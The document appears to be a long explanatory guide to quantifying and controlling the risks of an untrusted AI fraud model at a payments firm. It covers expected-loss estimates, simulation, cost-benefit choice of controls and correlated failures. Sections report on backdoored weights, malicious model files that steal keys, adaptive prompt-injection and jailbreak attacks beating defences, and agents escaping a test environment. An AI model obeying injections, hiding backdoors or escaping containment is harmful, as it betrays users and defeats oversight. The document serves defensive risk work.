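The results also depend on what the assessor can see. Only 15 of the method's 62 controls were visible in public code, and the assessor scored a control as absent if the expected file was missing. A project with an excellent but private plan for handling incidents would be scored as having none. The choice of rules also affects the results. When the researchers treated every control as essential, all five projects scored the maximum of 324 and the improvements made no difference.

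The method also did not remove human judgement. Two assessors used the same files and written criteria to score the same 15 controls in two projects, and they agreed exactly on 60% of the scores. Their scores were within one level of each other in 29 of the 30 cases.

The payments firm could use such scores to compare suppliers or to show an auditor what it had checked. They would help less against a dishonest maker, who can publish hashes, a bill of materials and a tidy scanning set-up along with a malicious model. The levels also aren't probabilities, because Huang and colleagues do not estimate how often anyone attempts an attack or allow for attackers who change their approach. The firm therefore cannot multiply a feasibility level by £3 million to get an expected loss.

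### Estimating losses in money

If the firm estimates the loss from a scenario in money, it can compare that loss with the price of a control or the cost of extra false alarms from the documented rival. The usual method is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), in which analysts estimate how often a loss will happen and how much each one will cost. They can split the frequency into how often somebody tries and how often an attempt succeeds.

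*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) adapts this approach to AI. It sorts threats into nine groups, such as poisoning, unreliable outputs and supply chain, and links each group to the kinds of loss it causes. A privacy failure, for instance, leads to a loss of confidentiality and to legal costs. The analyst turns the relevant threats into specific scenarios, estimates a range of frequencies and costs for each, and runs a simulation.

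The payments firm's estimates, all invented, are these:

| Scenario | Probability per year | Cost | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A**: code in the file steals customer data | 4% | £3 million | £120,000 |
| **B**: a trigger gets fraudulent payments approved | 2% | £5 million | £100,000 |
| **C**: fraudsters learn what the model misses | 30% | £400,000 | £120,000 |
| **Total** | | | **£340,000** |

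The cost of A includes the investigation, customer notifications, fines, and lost customers. For B, the firm assumes an attacker takes £20,000 a day for 250 days before anyone notices. C costs less because the method spreads among criminals, causing a sudden rise in fraud that is easier to spot.

A and C have the same expected loss but would affect the firm very differently. At these rates, C would happen about once every three years, and the firm could budget for it. A would happen about once in 25 years and could wipe out a year's profit.

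#### Simulating a year

A Monte Carlo simulation shows this difference by simulating the coming year many thousands of times. Each time, it picks a probability and a cost for every scenario from the analyst's ranges, uses the probability to randomly determine whether the scenario happens, and adds up the losses. The analyst can then see how often the total exceeds any given amount.

The firm can work out the answer by hand if it uses single figures instead of ranges. If each scenario happens at most once a year and none affects the others, the chance of a year without any loss is 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.70, or about 66%.

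| Loss in the year | Chance |
|---|---|
| None | 65.9% |
| £400,000 (C alone) | 28.2% |
| £3 million or more (A, B or both, with or without C) | 5.9% |

The firm therefore has about a 1 in 17 chance of losing at least £3 million in a year, which the average of £340,000 doesn't show.

The assumption that A and B are independent is doubtful, because a malicious maker could be behind both. If they are independent, both happen in only 0.08% of years. In the extreme case where B happens only in years when A does, both happen in 2% of years, and the firm loses at least £8 million each time. The expected annual loss is £340,000 either way, because it is the sum of each scenario's expected loss. A firm that could survive a loss of £5 million but not £8 million should investigate whether A and B are connected before trusting a simulation that assumes they are independent.

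### Where the numbers come from

#### Incident records

Huwyler classified 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, recorded between 30 May and 17 November 2025. Misuse accounted for 81, unreliable outputs for 36 and the supply chain for 7. The other six groups, including poisoning, accounted for the remaining 9.

The 5% figure for supply-chain attacks is a share of reported incidents, so it doesn't show that such attacks are rare. The firm needs to know what share of organisations using AI components suffer a loss each year, and the records don't contain that rate because nobody recorded how many organisations used the components without trouble. The records also omit incidents that nobody noticed or made public. Huwyler suspects that these include cases of biased models and of drift, the gradual decline in a model's accuracy as the world changes. A working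 backdoor would be even less likely to appear in the records.

Records of past attacks offer little help in estimating likelihood. *Cyber Security Risks to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the UK government commissioned from Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University, found few suitable cases. It lists 23, but some are demonstrations by researchers rather than real attacks and cannot be counted towards a frequency.

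Costs are sometimes easier to find than likelihoods, though published figures tend to come from disasters. NCSC cites Zillow, an American property company that reported losses of around $300 million after its pricing model failed to keep up with the housing market. The case shows that a model can cause large losses without an attacker, but a payments firm can't use it to estimate its own costs. The firm's payment volumes, customer numbers and past fraud losses are a better basis for that estimate.

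#### Counts of malicious models

The searches of public hubs described earlier found rates from about 1 malicious model in 900 down to 5 in 3.27 million, or about 1 in 650,000. Much of this 700-fold gap exists because the searches looked for different things. An assessor who picks one of these rates without checking what it covers could be wrong by a factor of hundreds. The rates also don't apply to agent skills, which come from other marketplaces with different checks.

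Based on the counts, the firm's expected loss of £120,000 for scenario A may be too high. If 1 model in 1,000 is malicious and every malicious model leads to a £3 million loss, the expected loss is £3,000, one fortieth of the firm's figure. Because the scans were clean, the expected loss should be even lower.

By choosing 4%, the firm has judged that this model is much more dangerous than the average one. Its reasons are that the maker is anonymous and could not answer basic questions, the file format allows code to run, and a payments firm is an attractive target. The 4% also covers any new versions the firm installs during the year, which nobody has scanned yet. These reasons support an above-average figure, but not 4% specifically. The analyst should record the reasons next to the number and check whether the firm would decide differently if the true figure were 0.1%.

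#### The firm's own history

Scenario C has the best evidence. Suppose that in three of the past ten years, fraudsters found a gap in the firm's existing checks and shared it widely, which gives the 30%. Ten years is a small sample, and this record is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. C's expected loss could therefore be anything from about £27,000 to £261,000 a year, and that range doesn't account for whether the new model is easier to fool than the old checks.

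#### Expert judgement

For scenario B, the firm has neither a history nor a count, because the hub searches looked for malicious code and not for backdoors in weights. It has to ask people who know about such attacks. They will find it easier to estimate the steps separately than to produce a single figure for the whole scenario. An expert might reason like this:

- There is a 5% chance that the model contains a backdoor.
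- If it does, there is a 50% chance that the attacker finds out during the year that the firm uses it.
- If the attacker finds out, there is an 80% chance that the fraud works.

0.05 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 2% a year

Splitting up the estimate also shows that the 5% is its weakest part. There is hardly any evidence for that figure, while the firm's own security staff can say something useful about the second and third steps.

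The experts should write down their estimates before discussing them, because the first or most senior person to speak tends to sway the others. They should give ranges as well as single figures. If one expert thinks a 10% chance of a backdoor is far too high and another thinks it is too low, the firm learns more from their reasons than from the average of their estimates.

#### Attackers who adapt

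Past frequencies are a less reliable guide to attacks than to hard disk failures, because attackers respond to a firm's defences and disks do not. Once attackers adjust their files to pass a hub's scanner, for example, the scanner's measured detection rate is out of date. New tools also change how often attacks happen. An AI agent made the malicious Llama model that JFrog found in November 2026, and if agents make such attacks easy, counts from earlier years will underestimate how many to expect.

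Adaptation can also help a firm, since criminals may leave a well-defended firm alone and attack an easier one. This makes it hard to correct an old attack frequency by simply raising it. NCSC handled the problem by revising its estimates between 2022 and 2025, when it raised its rating of the likelihood of a successful attack on Ireland's water sector from "unlikely" to "real possibility", partly because attackers increasingly target equipment regardless of where it is installed.

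An assessor can also consider what an attacker could gain. Password-stealing code can benefit the attacker no matter who loads the file, whereas the backdoor is useful only if the attacker finds a firm that uses the model. This is a good reason to put B's probability below A's, but the reason would be weaker if the model became popular with payments firms.

### How the range for scenario B changes the total

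The 2% for scenario B depends on the 5% chance that the model contains a backdoor. Suppose one of the firm's experts would put that chance at 1% and another at 25%. With the other two steps unchanged, B's probability could be as low as 0.4% a year or as high as 10%. A and C together contribute £240,000, so the total changes like this:

| Probability of B | Expected loss from B | Total for all three scenarios |
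|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | £20,000 | £260,000 |
| 2% | £100,000 | £340,000 |
| 10% | £500,000 | £740,000 |

At the low end, B is the smallest of the three risks and hardly matters, but at the high end it accounts for two thirds of the total.

The range can also change the average. The high figure is five times the middle one and the low figure is a fifth of it, so B can add £400,000 to the central total but take away only £80,000. If the firm considered every probability between 0.4% and 10% equally likely, the average would be 5.2%, B's expected loss would be £260,000 and the total would be £500,000. An analyst who enters such a range in a simulation program and accepts the default settings may unintentionally add £160,000 to the result.

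The payments firm thinks the low end of the range is much more likely than the high end, because the attack is difficult and criminals have easier ones. It therefore keeps 2% as its average for B and records a total inherent risk of £340,000 a year. It writes the range of £260,000 to £740,000 beside that figure and notes that the range reflects doubt about B alone.

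## Choosing controls in proportion to the risk

The payments firm estimates its inherent risk at £340,000 a year. For each scenario, it can avoid, reduce, transfer or accept the risk.

The firm can avoid a risk by stopping the activity that creates it, or reduce the risk by applying controls. If it chose the documented rival, it would avoid the risk scenarios for this model, but it would have more false alarms and take on any risks the rival brings. It could also avoid part of the risk by using the model only for small payments.

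The firm can transfer a risk by arranging for someone else, usually an insurer or a supplier, to pay for the loss. The firm can't get compensation from an anonymous hub account, so that leaves insurance. An insurer normally charges more than it expects to pay out, so the firm would lose money on the policy in an average year. The policy would be worth buying if it covered a loss that could close the firm. But insurance covers only the firm's financial loss. It doesn't help a customer whose data a thief has copied, and a regulator will still hold the firm responsible.

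Accepting a risk means that someone with the authority to do so decides to bear it and records the decision. The firm can't accept the whole £340,000 and still follow the European standard, because ETSI requires mitigating controls for a poorly documented component. It can accept only the risk that remains after it has applied such controls.

### Writing a control down

A plan to "monitor the model" is too vague to cost or to check. A usable specification names the scenario, explains how the control works, makes one person responsible, and states the expected effect and how somebody will check it. The payments firm might specify one of its controls like this (the details are invented):

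| Entry | Second check on large payments |
|---|---|
| Scenario | B: a trigger gets fraudulent payments approved |
| How it works | When the model approves a large payment, the firm's older fraud rules examine it too. If they object, an analyst decides. |
| Owner | Head of fraud operations |
| Expected effect | Cuts the cost of B from £5 million to £1 million and leaves its likelihood at 2% a year |
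| How to check it | Each month, testers replace the model's score with "approve" on a set of known large frauds and count how many the second check stops |

In the monthly test, the testers force every score to "approve" to find out how well the check would work if an attacker controlled the model completely. They don't need the real trigger, which nobody knows. Sotiropoulos similarly advises designers to give each control its own test cases.

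Assessors should state whether they expect a control to change the likelihood of a failure or the harm it would cause. Otherwise two people can easily claim the same reduction in risk for two different controls.

### Limiting what the component can reach

Converting the fraud model to safetensors, a format that stores only weights, would stop the model file from running code when the firm's servers load it. Loading the original file for conversion would run any code in it, so the firm should convert it on an isolated machine and wipe that machine afterwards. The firm should also write its own code for the model's structure, or at least read the maker's code before running it. Staff should then record the new file's hash and confirm that both versions give the same scores on sample payments. The conversion copies the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in them would remain.

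Isolation limits the harm malicious code can do if it gets in. If the firm removes the scoring server's database password and blocks every connection except the one that brings in payments and returns scores, malicious code on the server has little to steal and nowhere to send it. The block should include the model hub, since the malicious Llama model that JFrog found sent stolen keys to Hugging Face. Sotiropoulos suggests storing approved models in an internal repository and using only those in production, so the scoring server never needs to contact the hub.

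A firm can't isolate a hosted model this way because the firm's data has to go to the provider. It can send less data instead, for example by removing names and account numbers that the model doesn't need.

Least privilege means granting only the permissions a task requires, and it matters most for AI agents. For a chatbot connected to other systems, Sotiropoulos recommends listing every connection with its permissions and asking a security specialist what harm the chatbot could do with them. The specialist should consider what could happen if the chatbot used the connections in the wrong order or for the wrong purpose. An agent that can both read customer records and send emails could leak the records, though either permission alone might look harmless.

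Removing unneeded functions closes possible routes to harm. If a company uses a speech and text model only for written customer support, it can block the speech functions at the API. The fraud model has no obvious functions to remove, so this control would not help the payments firm.

### Why limits work on a component nobody can verify

A limit works even if the fraud model's weights contain a backdoor that nobody can find, because the firm enforces the limit outside the model. Similarly, a shop owner who knows nothing about a new cashier can limit a theft by never leaving more than £200 in the till.

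The scoring server passes on only a score, whatever the weights compute, and the firm's own software decides what to do with it. A hostile model could therefore do no worse than give every payment the most harmful score. The firm can work out the damage from that without understanding the weights, then reduce it by restricting which payments the model can approve alone. Even a backdoor of the kind that Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable can't connect an isolated server to the internet. Sotiropoulos asks for the same kind of reasoning when he advises assessors to cover every possible state of a model, not just the expected ones.

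The OCC, which regulates national banks in the US, similarly suggests in a framework for its examiners that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is (OCC, 2026). A simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The framework is mainly for generative models and agents, and it refers banks to separate principles for models like the fraud detector, but the reasoning applies to those too.

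The argument fails if the component itself has to enforce the limit. Taking away an agent's email tool is a strong control, while telling it never to send emails is a weak one, because a prompt injection may cause it to send one anyway. Limits can also have flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a restricted test environment. No limit can remove the harm a component could do within its permitted job. If the fraud model may approve small payments on its own, a backdoor can still make it approve small fraudulent payments.

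### Checking the component's decisions

A second check helps only if it catches some of what the first misses. Suppose two fraud detectors each miss 10% of frauds. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 1% of frauds. If they always miss the same frauds, 10% still get through. Two models from the same hub may share a base model or training data, and so share a backdoor. The payments firm's older rules are a better second check, even if they are less accurate on average, because the hub model's maker had no influence over them.

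Human approval suits actions that are rare and could do serious harm, such as releasing a very large payment or deleting a database. It works badly when people have to approve hundreds of actions a day, because they stop reading the requests. The reviewer also needs information that the model didn't produce. An analyst who sees little besides the model's score will probably approve a payment that contains the trigger.

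When an organisation relies on human oversight as a control, ETSI requires it to build, verify and maintain technical measures so that the oversight reduces the risk (5.1.4-3). Adding an "approve" button would not be enough, but a firm could meet the requirement by showing analysts the customer's recent payments and occasionally adding a known fraudulent payment to the queue to check whether they stop it.

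### Catching failures early and having a way back

In a staged deployment, the component starts with work in which mistakes do little harm. The fraud model could first score payments without affecting them, then handle small payments, and then larger ones if the results are good. A mismatch between the training data and the firm's customers should show up early, while losses are small, but a backdoor might stay hidden because an attacker can wait to use it until the model handles larger sums.

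Monitoring reduces the cost of a failure by shortening it. The firm's estimate for B assumes that an attacker takes £20,000 a day for 250 days. If the firm noticed the theft after 25 days, the loss would be £500,000 instead of £5 million. To notice it that early, the firm would have to watch something the model doesn't control, such as customers' reports of payments they never made.

ETSI recommends analysing logs for anomalies and unexpected behaviour (5.4.2-2). Sotiropoulos gives two examples for a fraud detector: an unusual number of high-risk queries, which may mean that somebody is probing the model, and a 20% jump in fraud signals, which triggers an investigation. NIST (2026) argues for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems, using a mathematical proof that extends Gödel's logic to AI. This argument is for monitoring in general, so the firm still has to estimate how much fraud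 its own monitoring would catch.

A warning is of little use if the firm can't switch the model off. ETSI therefore says that system operators should be able to restore a "known good state" (5.2.1-3.1). For a fraud detector, Sotiropoulos suggests manual processes that keep the business running until staff can restore a tested version. If a model from a hub had a backdoor from the start, every saved copy contains it, so restoring last month's copy won't remove it. The payments firm should keep its old fraud checks ready to take over instead.

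### Contract terms

A contract can require a supplier to give notice before changing a hosted model, delete data after a set time, report break-ins promptly or let the customer run security tests. ETSI recommends that contracts with cloud providers support its other requirements for secure infrastructure (5.2.2-6).

Contracts influence how a supplier behaves and who pays if something goes wrong, but they don't stop an attacker who has broken into the supplier's systems. A promise to delete data is also hard for the customer to verify, so a firm should first avoid sending sensitive data where it can. The fraud model's maker has agreed only to a licence, so the payments firm has no supplier to hold to a contract.

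### The UK guide's controls for two components

In the guide's version of the fraud example, Sotiropoulos lists three mitigating controls to go with the scans and adversarial tests:

- closer real-time monitoring that looks for anomalies
- a staggered deployment, which starts with low-risk cases in a controlled environment
- a contract with former members of the model's development team to help with testing

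The first two suit the payments firm. The third requires the firm to identify the team, and it has only the name of a hub account. The third option would also be risky if the maker were malicious, because the firm would be paying the attacker to learn about its defences. A firm that did hire former developers should use their knowledge to design tests and have someone else run them.

This short list does not mention isolation or safe file formats, so it offers little protection against code hidden in the file that the scans miss. Other parts of the guide call for least privilege and an internal repository, but a firm that read only the entry on untrusted components could overlook them.

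Another of the guide's four cases is the multilingual chatbot API with little documentation. The company that uses it tests the API with hostile inputs and validates what users type before passing it on. It also limits how many requests each user can make, looks for patterns that suggest an attack and watches for unexpected behaviour. All of these controls work on the traffic to and from the model, because the company doesn't have the model itself. The guide's recovery advice for chatbots also suits this case. If the API fails or becomes unreliable, the company switches to a backup provider or, failing that, to pre-written replies.

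### NIST's control overlays

The most detailed list of controls for AI may eventually come from NIST's overlays for SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security and privacy controls for any kind of computer system. An overlay is a selection from that catalogue, adapted to one kind of system or situation. An organisation with a fraud-detection model could start from the overlay for predictive AI instead of reading the whole catalogue.

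NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) is the project's official page. NIST called the project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS, until 20 October 2026, when it became COSIS. The new name follows an executive order of 29 September that told US departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The project still covers ordinary AI systems, including simple predictive models. It has five planned use cases:

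- adapting and using generative models, such as AI assistants
- using and fine-tuning predictive models
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for developers

The overlays are still unfinished. In an outline for a January 2026 workshop, NIST (2026) planned to release drafts of an introductory volume and the predictive AI overlay by the third quarter of the US fiscal year, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027. When NIST updated the project page on 20 October, the page still had only the January outline and a concept paper from August 2025, so the drafts appear to be late.

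In the outline, NIST plans to choose controls by starting from attacks in its own classification, matching each one to controls in SP 800-53, setting aside the controls that an organisation should already have, and adapting the rest to the use case. The candidates for predictive AI include least privilege, process isolation, measures to stop data leaving the system, and procedures for failing safely. The payments firm could use this list now to look for gaps in its own controls.

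Each entry in the proposed template gives the control's code and name, the stages of the model's life it applies to, any assumptions, advice on adapting it, and the attack it addresses. The template has no field for an owner or an expected effect, which a general document couldn't supply, so the firm has to add both.

The outline assumes that the organisation already has NIST's standard controls for systems of moderate importance. A small firm without those controls could mistake the overlay for a complete list and miss basic protections. The January outline also relies on the 2025 edition of the attack classification. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that concentrates on agents, with comments open until 18 December. NIST may therefore have to redo some of the matching, particularly for the agent overlays.

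### How much control to buy

ETSI's provision on cost and risk tolerance (5.1.3-1.3) gives no method for weighing the two. An EU regulation for certain digital businesses, such as cloud providers, is slightly more specific (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024). It requires them to consider "the cost of implementation in relation to the expected benefit", along with evidence of how well their existing measures work.

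The payments firm can make this comparison because it has estimated its losses in money. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces a draft guide on describing technology risks in financial terms and by their effects on an organisation's mission and reputation. Executives can then compare technology risks with other business risks when they allocate a budget.

As a basic rule, a firm should buy a control if it prevents losses greater than its cost. The firm has to apply the rule to each control separately, because a package can be worth its cost even when one of the controls in it is not. Suppose, with invented figures, that one control costs £10,000 and prevents losses of £95,000 by itself, and that adding a second costs £40,000 and prevents only another £5,000. The firm should buy only the first, even though the two together cost £50,000 and prevent losses of £100,000.

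The cost of a control has to include its effect on the business. A second check takes analysts' time and delays some genuine payments, which reduces the benefit of a model chosen for its few false alarms. The control's own benefit depends on how the organisation uses the component. Sotiropoulos rates prompt injection hidden in documents as a high risk for a chatbot that helps with recruitment, but a low risk for one that summarises internal documents. The same filter could therefore be worth paying for only in the recruitment chatbot.

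The rule has an exception for disasters. A firm that would close after losing £5 million may sensibly pay more than the average saving for a control that prevents such a loss.

### The Gordon-Loeb model and the 37% rule

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), asked how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information. In their model, v is the probability of a breach if the firm spends nothing, and L is the loss from a breach, so the expected loss is vL. After the firm spends an amount z, the probability falls to S(z). The firm's net benefit is:

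(v − S(z)) × L − z

The firm should keep spending until the last pound reduces the expected loss by one pound. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of curves for S(z) and found that, for both, the best amount to spend is never more than about 37% (1/e) of the expected loss. For an expected loss of £120,000, the limit is about £44,000. The best amount is often much lower and sometimes zero.

Yuliy Baryshnikov showed in 2012 that the limit holds for a much wider class of curves. The condition is that each extra pound removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the pound before it. The reason takes only a few steps:

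1. Let x be the share of the original risk that remains at the best level of spending. The remaining expected loss is xvL.
2. At that point the last pound removes one pound of expected loss, which is a share 1/(xvL) of what remains.
3. By the condition, every earlier pound removed at least that share. Spending z pounds at that rate or faster brings the risk down to x only if ln(1/x) is at least z/(xvL), where ln is the natural logarithm.
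4. Rearranging gives z ≤ x ln(1/x) × vL. The largest possible value of x ln(1/x) is 1/e, so z can't be more than about 37% of vL.

The model also assumes that the firm knows the curve, cares only about averages and faces attackers who don't respond to its defences, none of which is quite true of the payments firm.

The limit does not hold for every curve that fits Gordon and Loeb's basic assumptions, a question they had left open. In 2006, Jan Willemson constructed a curve for which the best amount to spend reaches 50% of the expected loss. By relaxing the assumptions slightly, he found others for which that amount comes arbitrarily close to 100%. Kjell Hausken also published curves that break the limit in 2006, including some in which the first pounds spent reduce the risk only a little and later ones reduce it more.

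Suppose a firm faces an expected loss of £120,000, and every pound it spends removes £1.20 of that loss until none is left. It should spend £100,000, which is 83% of the expected loss, because that removes all of it. All-or-nothing controls also break the rule. Blocking half of a server's routes to the internet doesn't halve the risk of theft, because malicious code can use the other half.

The 37% figure is therefore best used as a prompt for review. If a firm plans to spend more than that on one risk, it should ask whether a cheaper version of the control would provide most of the protection.

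### The payments firm's choice

The payments firm considers four controls. The costs and savings are invented, and all of them are for one year.

| Control | Scenario | Cost | Expected loss without it | Expected loss with it | Saving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe format and isolation | A | £15,000 | £120,000 | £6,000 | £114,000 | Buy |
| Second check on large payments | B | £40,000 | £100,000 | £20,000 | £80,000 | Buy |
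| Monitoring | C | £50,000 | £120,000 | £60,000 | £60,000 | Buy |
| Specialist backdoor scan | B | £30,000 | £100,000 | £88,000 | £12,000 | Reject |

The safe format and isolation cut the likelihood of A by 95%. The firm keeps the remaining 5% to allow for flaws in the loading software or the isolation. This control saves £7.60 for every pound spent, so the firm would fund it first if money were short.

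The second check doesn't make B less likely, but it stops the attacker from taking large sums. The firm estimates that the attacker could still take £4,000 a day in smaller payments, or £1 million over 250 days. At a likelihood of 2% a year, the expected loss is £20,000 a year.

Monitoring has the narrowest margin. The firm expects it to halve the loss from C by spotting new kinds of fraud sooner, which would save £10,000 more than the monitoring costs. If it cut that loss by less than about 42%, it would cost more than it saved.

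The backdoor scan would cost £30,000 because outside specialists would have to adapt research methods to a fraud model. The firm expects it to cut the likelihood of B by only 12%, because it could miss many kinds of backdoor. The scan is worth even less than the table shows, because once the second check is in place, B's expected loss is only £20,000, and 12% of that is £2,400. Even a perfect scan could save no more than £20,000.

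The firm should also test whether its decisions would hold if its estimates were wrong. The second check pays for itself on average only if B's likelihood is above 1% a year. At 0.4%, the low end of the firm's range, it would save £16,000 and cost £40,000. The firm might still buy it, because it cuts the worst loss from £5 million to £1 million. Rejecting the scan is fairly safe, because even at 10%, the high end, it would save only £12,000 once the second check was in place. The decision about scenario A is less clear. The safe format and isolation pay for themselves if A's likelihood is above about 0.5%, but if it were 0.1% instead of 4%, they would save only £2,850 a year.

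The three controls cost £105,000 altogether, or 31% of the total inherent risk. However, the second check costs 40% of B's expected loss and monitoring costs 42% of C's, both above the Gordon-Loeb limit. The firm should therefore ask whether it could keep most of the benefit by monitoring only the riskiest merchants or raising the amount at which the second check begins. If there is no cheaper version, exceeding the limit is not a reason to refuse a control that saves more than it costs.

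With these controls, the firm plans to reduce its expected annual loss from £340,000 to £86,000, made up of £6,000 for A, £20,000 for B and £60,000 for C. In calculating this planned residual risk, the firm assumes that every control will work as well as expected.

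## Working out the risk that remains

To find out whether its residual risk is really the planned £86,000 a year, the payments firm has to test each control and replace the planned effect with the measured one. It does this one scenario at a time, because a control can work well against one scenario and do nothing about another:

residual loss = likelihood × (1 − a) × cost × (1 − b)

Here a is the fraction by which the controls cut the likelihood, and b is the fraction by which they cut the cost. For scenario A (stolen customer data), the planned 95% cut in likelihood gives 0.04 × 0.05 × £3 million, or £6,000 a year. For scenario B (the hidden trigger), the planned 80% cut in cost gives 0.02 × £5 million × 0.20, or £20,000 a year.

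The firm adds up these losses, then simulates the year again to see how likely a very large loss still is. It should also check the separate figures, because the total can fall even when one scenario hasn't improved. When Huang and colleagues strengthened only some of the controls in five software projects, the worst result for each project stayed the same.

### Controls that exist only on paper

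A control can appear in the plan, the budget and the records without working. The firewall settings on the payments firm's scoring server show what somebody meant to block. A tester can check whether the settings work by running a harmless program on the server that tries to open the payments database and contact an outside address.

*SAFE-AI*, MITRE's guide to securing systems that use AI (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), points out that a customer and a provider usually share the controls on a hosted AI service and must establish exactly who does what. Otherwise, each may assume that the other deletes old data, for instance, and both may record that control as in place when neither is doing it.

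Assessors can also mistake a model's ability to detect attacks for a control. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on web pages containing prompt injections, most of which came from real websites. Each model judged whether a page contained an attack and, in a separate run, carried out a user's task on the same page. In 74% of the cases where a model obeyed an injection, it recognised the page as an attack in the other run. A good detection score is therefore weak evidence that an agent will ignore the attacks it can detect. The detector has to be connected to something that blocks the page, and the assessor has to test the two together.

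False alarms also affect the remaining risk. GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model with the best overall detection score, flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages. Staff may switch off a detector that interrupts them this often, and the records would then list a control that is no longer running.

### One control counted twice

SAFE-AI sorts controls by the part of the system they protect: the environment, the platform, the models or the data. The same control may appear under several parts. This helps an assessor check that no part lacks protection, but an analyst who treats every entry as a separate reduction in risk will count some controls more than once.

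Suppose the payments firm lists the same isolation twice, as "network block" under the environment and as "least privilege" under the platform. If an analyst applies the 95% cut for both entries, scenario A's residual loss falls from £6,000 to £300, although nothing on the server has changed.

An analyst can also count evidence twice. The firm already counted the clean scans when it put scenario A's likelihood at 4%, so it can't then list them as a control that reduces the 4%. Scanning each new version before installing it would be a separate control, because the firm has not yet counted those scans.

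### Checks that fail together

Organisations use several layers of protection so that an attack has to get past all of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates the chance that an attack gets through as the product of the layers' miss rates, assuming the layers fail independently. Under that assumption, two checks that each miss 10% of attacks together miss only 1%.

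The calculation is wrong if the checks miss attacks for the same reason. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, and Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that it can undo the benefit of a spare. The beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for it. The model assumes that a fixed share of each part's failures comes from a cause that affects every part.

Suppose that 30% of each check's misses share a cause, perhaps because someone trained both checks on the same fraud records. Out of 1,000 attacks:

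- Each check misses 100.
- Both checks miss the same 30 because of the shared cause (0.3 × 0.1 = 3%).
- Each check misses another 70 for reasons of its own, and about 5 of these happen to coincide (0.07² = 0.49%).

About 3.5% of attacks get past both checks, three and a half times the 1% you would get by multiplying their miss rates as if they were independent. Adding a third check with the same weakness would hardly help, because that weakness alone lets 3% of attacks through. If all three checks were independent, together they would miss 0.1%.

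#### How often failures coincide

The 30% figure is invented, but studies have repeatedly found that supposedly separate systems fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. It also cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues of 12 AI models and 224 programming problems, in which a majority vote among five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently.

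According to *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), models from different providers make correlated errors, and a language model used as a checker often fails for the same reasons as the model it checks. Buying models from different suppliers therefore does not make their failures independent.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they attacked seven models on the same 1,024 tasks. They succeeded against all seven on 28% of the tasks. If the failures had been independent, their success rates against each model would imply only about 12%. On about nine in ten of the tasks where they beat the most resistant model, they also beat the other six. They adapted their attacks to each model separately, so the result shows that the models share vulnerable tasks, not that one text would fool them all.

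An assessor can measure the overlap by running both checks on the same attacks and counting how many get past both. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) notes that Bishop and colleagues did this for antivirus programs. But *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that the method reveals little about strong safeguards, because testers rarely get past them and so have few failures to count. Two independent checks that each miss 1% of attacks would both miss only 1 in 10,000. To support that figure, testers would need to run about 30,000 attacks with no joint misses. Without such evidence, it is safer to assume that some failures coincide.

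The payments firm doesn't need to assume independence for scenario B, because its monthly test already simulates a failed model by forcing every score to "approve".

### Attacks designed to beat the control

A control's measured effect also depends on the attacks used to test it. Researchers have often tested defences against a fixed list of known attacks. A real attacker can instead use an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

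Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences included added prompt instructions, extra model training, separate filters and tests meant to be hidden from attackers. The attackers were more than 500 people in an online competition and automated programs that adjusted to each defence. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human testers together succeeded in all of them.

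Later studies also found that defences protect less well against adaptive attacks, though the drop was not always as large. Chen and colleagues first replayed injections unchanged, then allowed up to 64 attempts per task, with changes after each failure. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences for small models.

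| Study | What it tested | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Two defences that change the prompt | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Nasr and colleagues | MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection | 2% | 96% |
| Chen and colleagues | Seven models working as web agents | 0.5% to 4% | 31% to 95% |
| *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* | Average of the best attack on each defence, for one small model | 21.7% | 41.8% |

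These percentages are not the chance that a single attempt works. In Chen and colleagues' test, for example, the attacker wins a task if any of the 64 attempts succeeds. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic in which attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in 4.7% of cases after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred.

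The remaining risk also depends on the attacker's skill. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind used groups of AI agents to attack seven models across 100 scenarios (*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, 2026). The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted every scenario when three weaker Gemini models attacked it with up to 150 attempts each. When Gemini 4 Argon was also the attacker, the defending copy resisted 87% of the scenarios, and with up to 320 attempts it resisted 66%. No other model resisted more than 10% at that limit.

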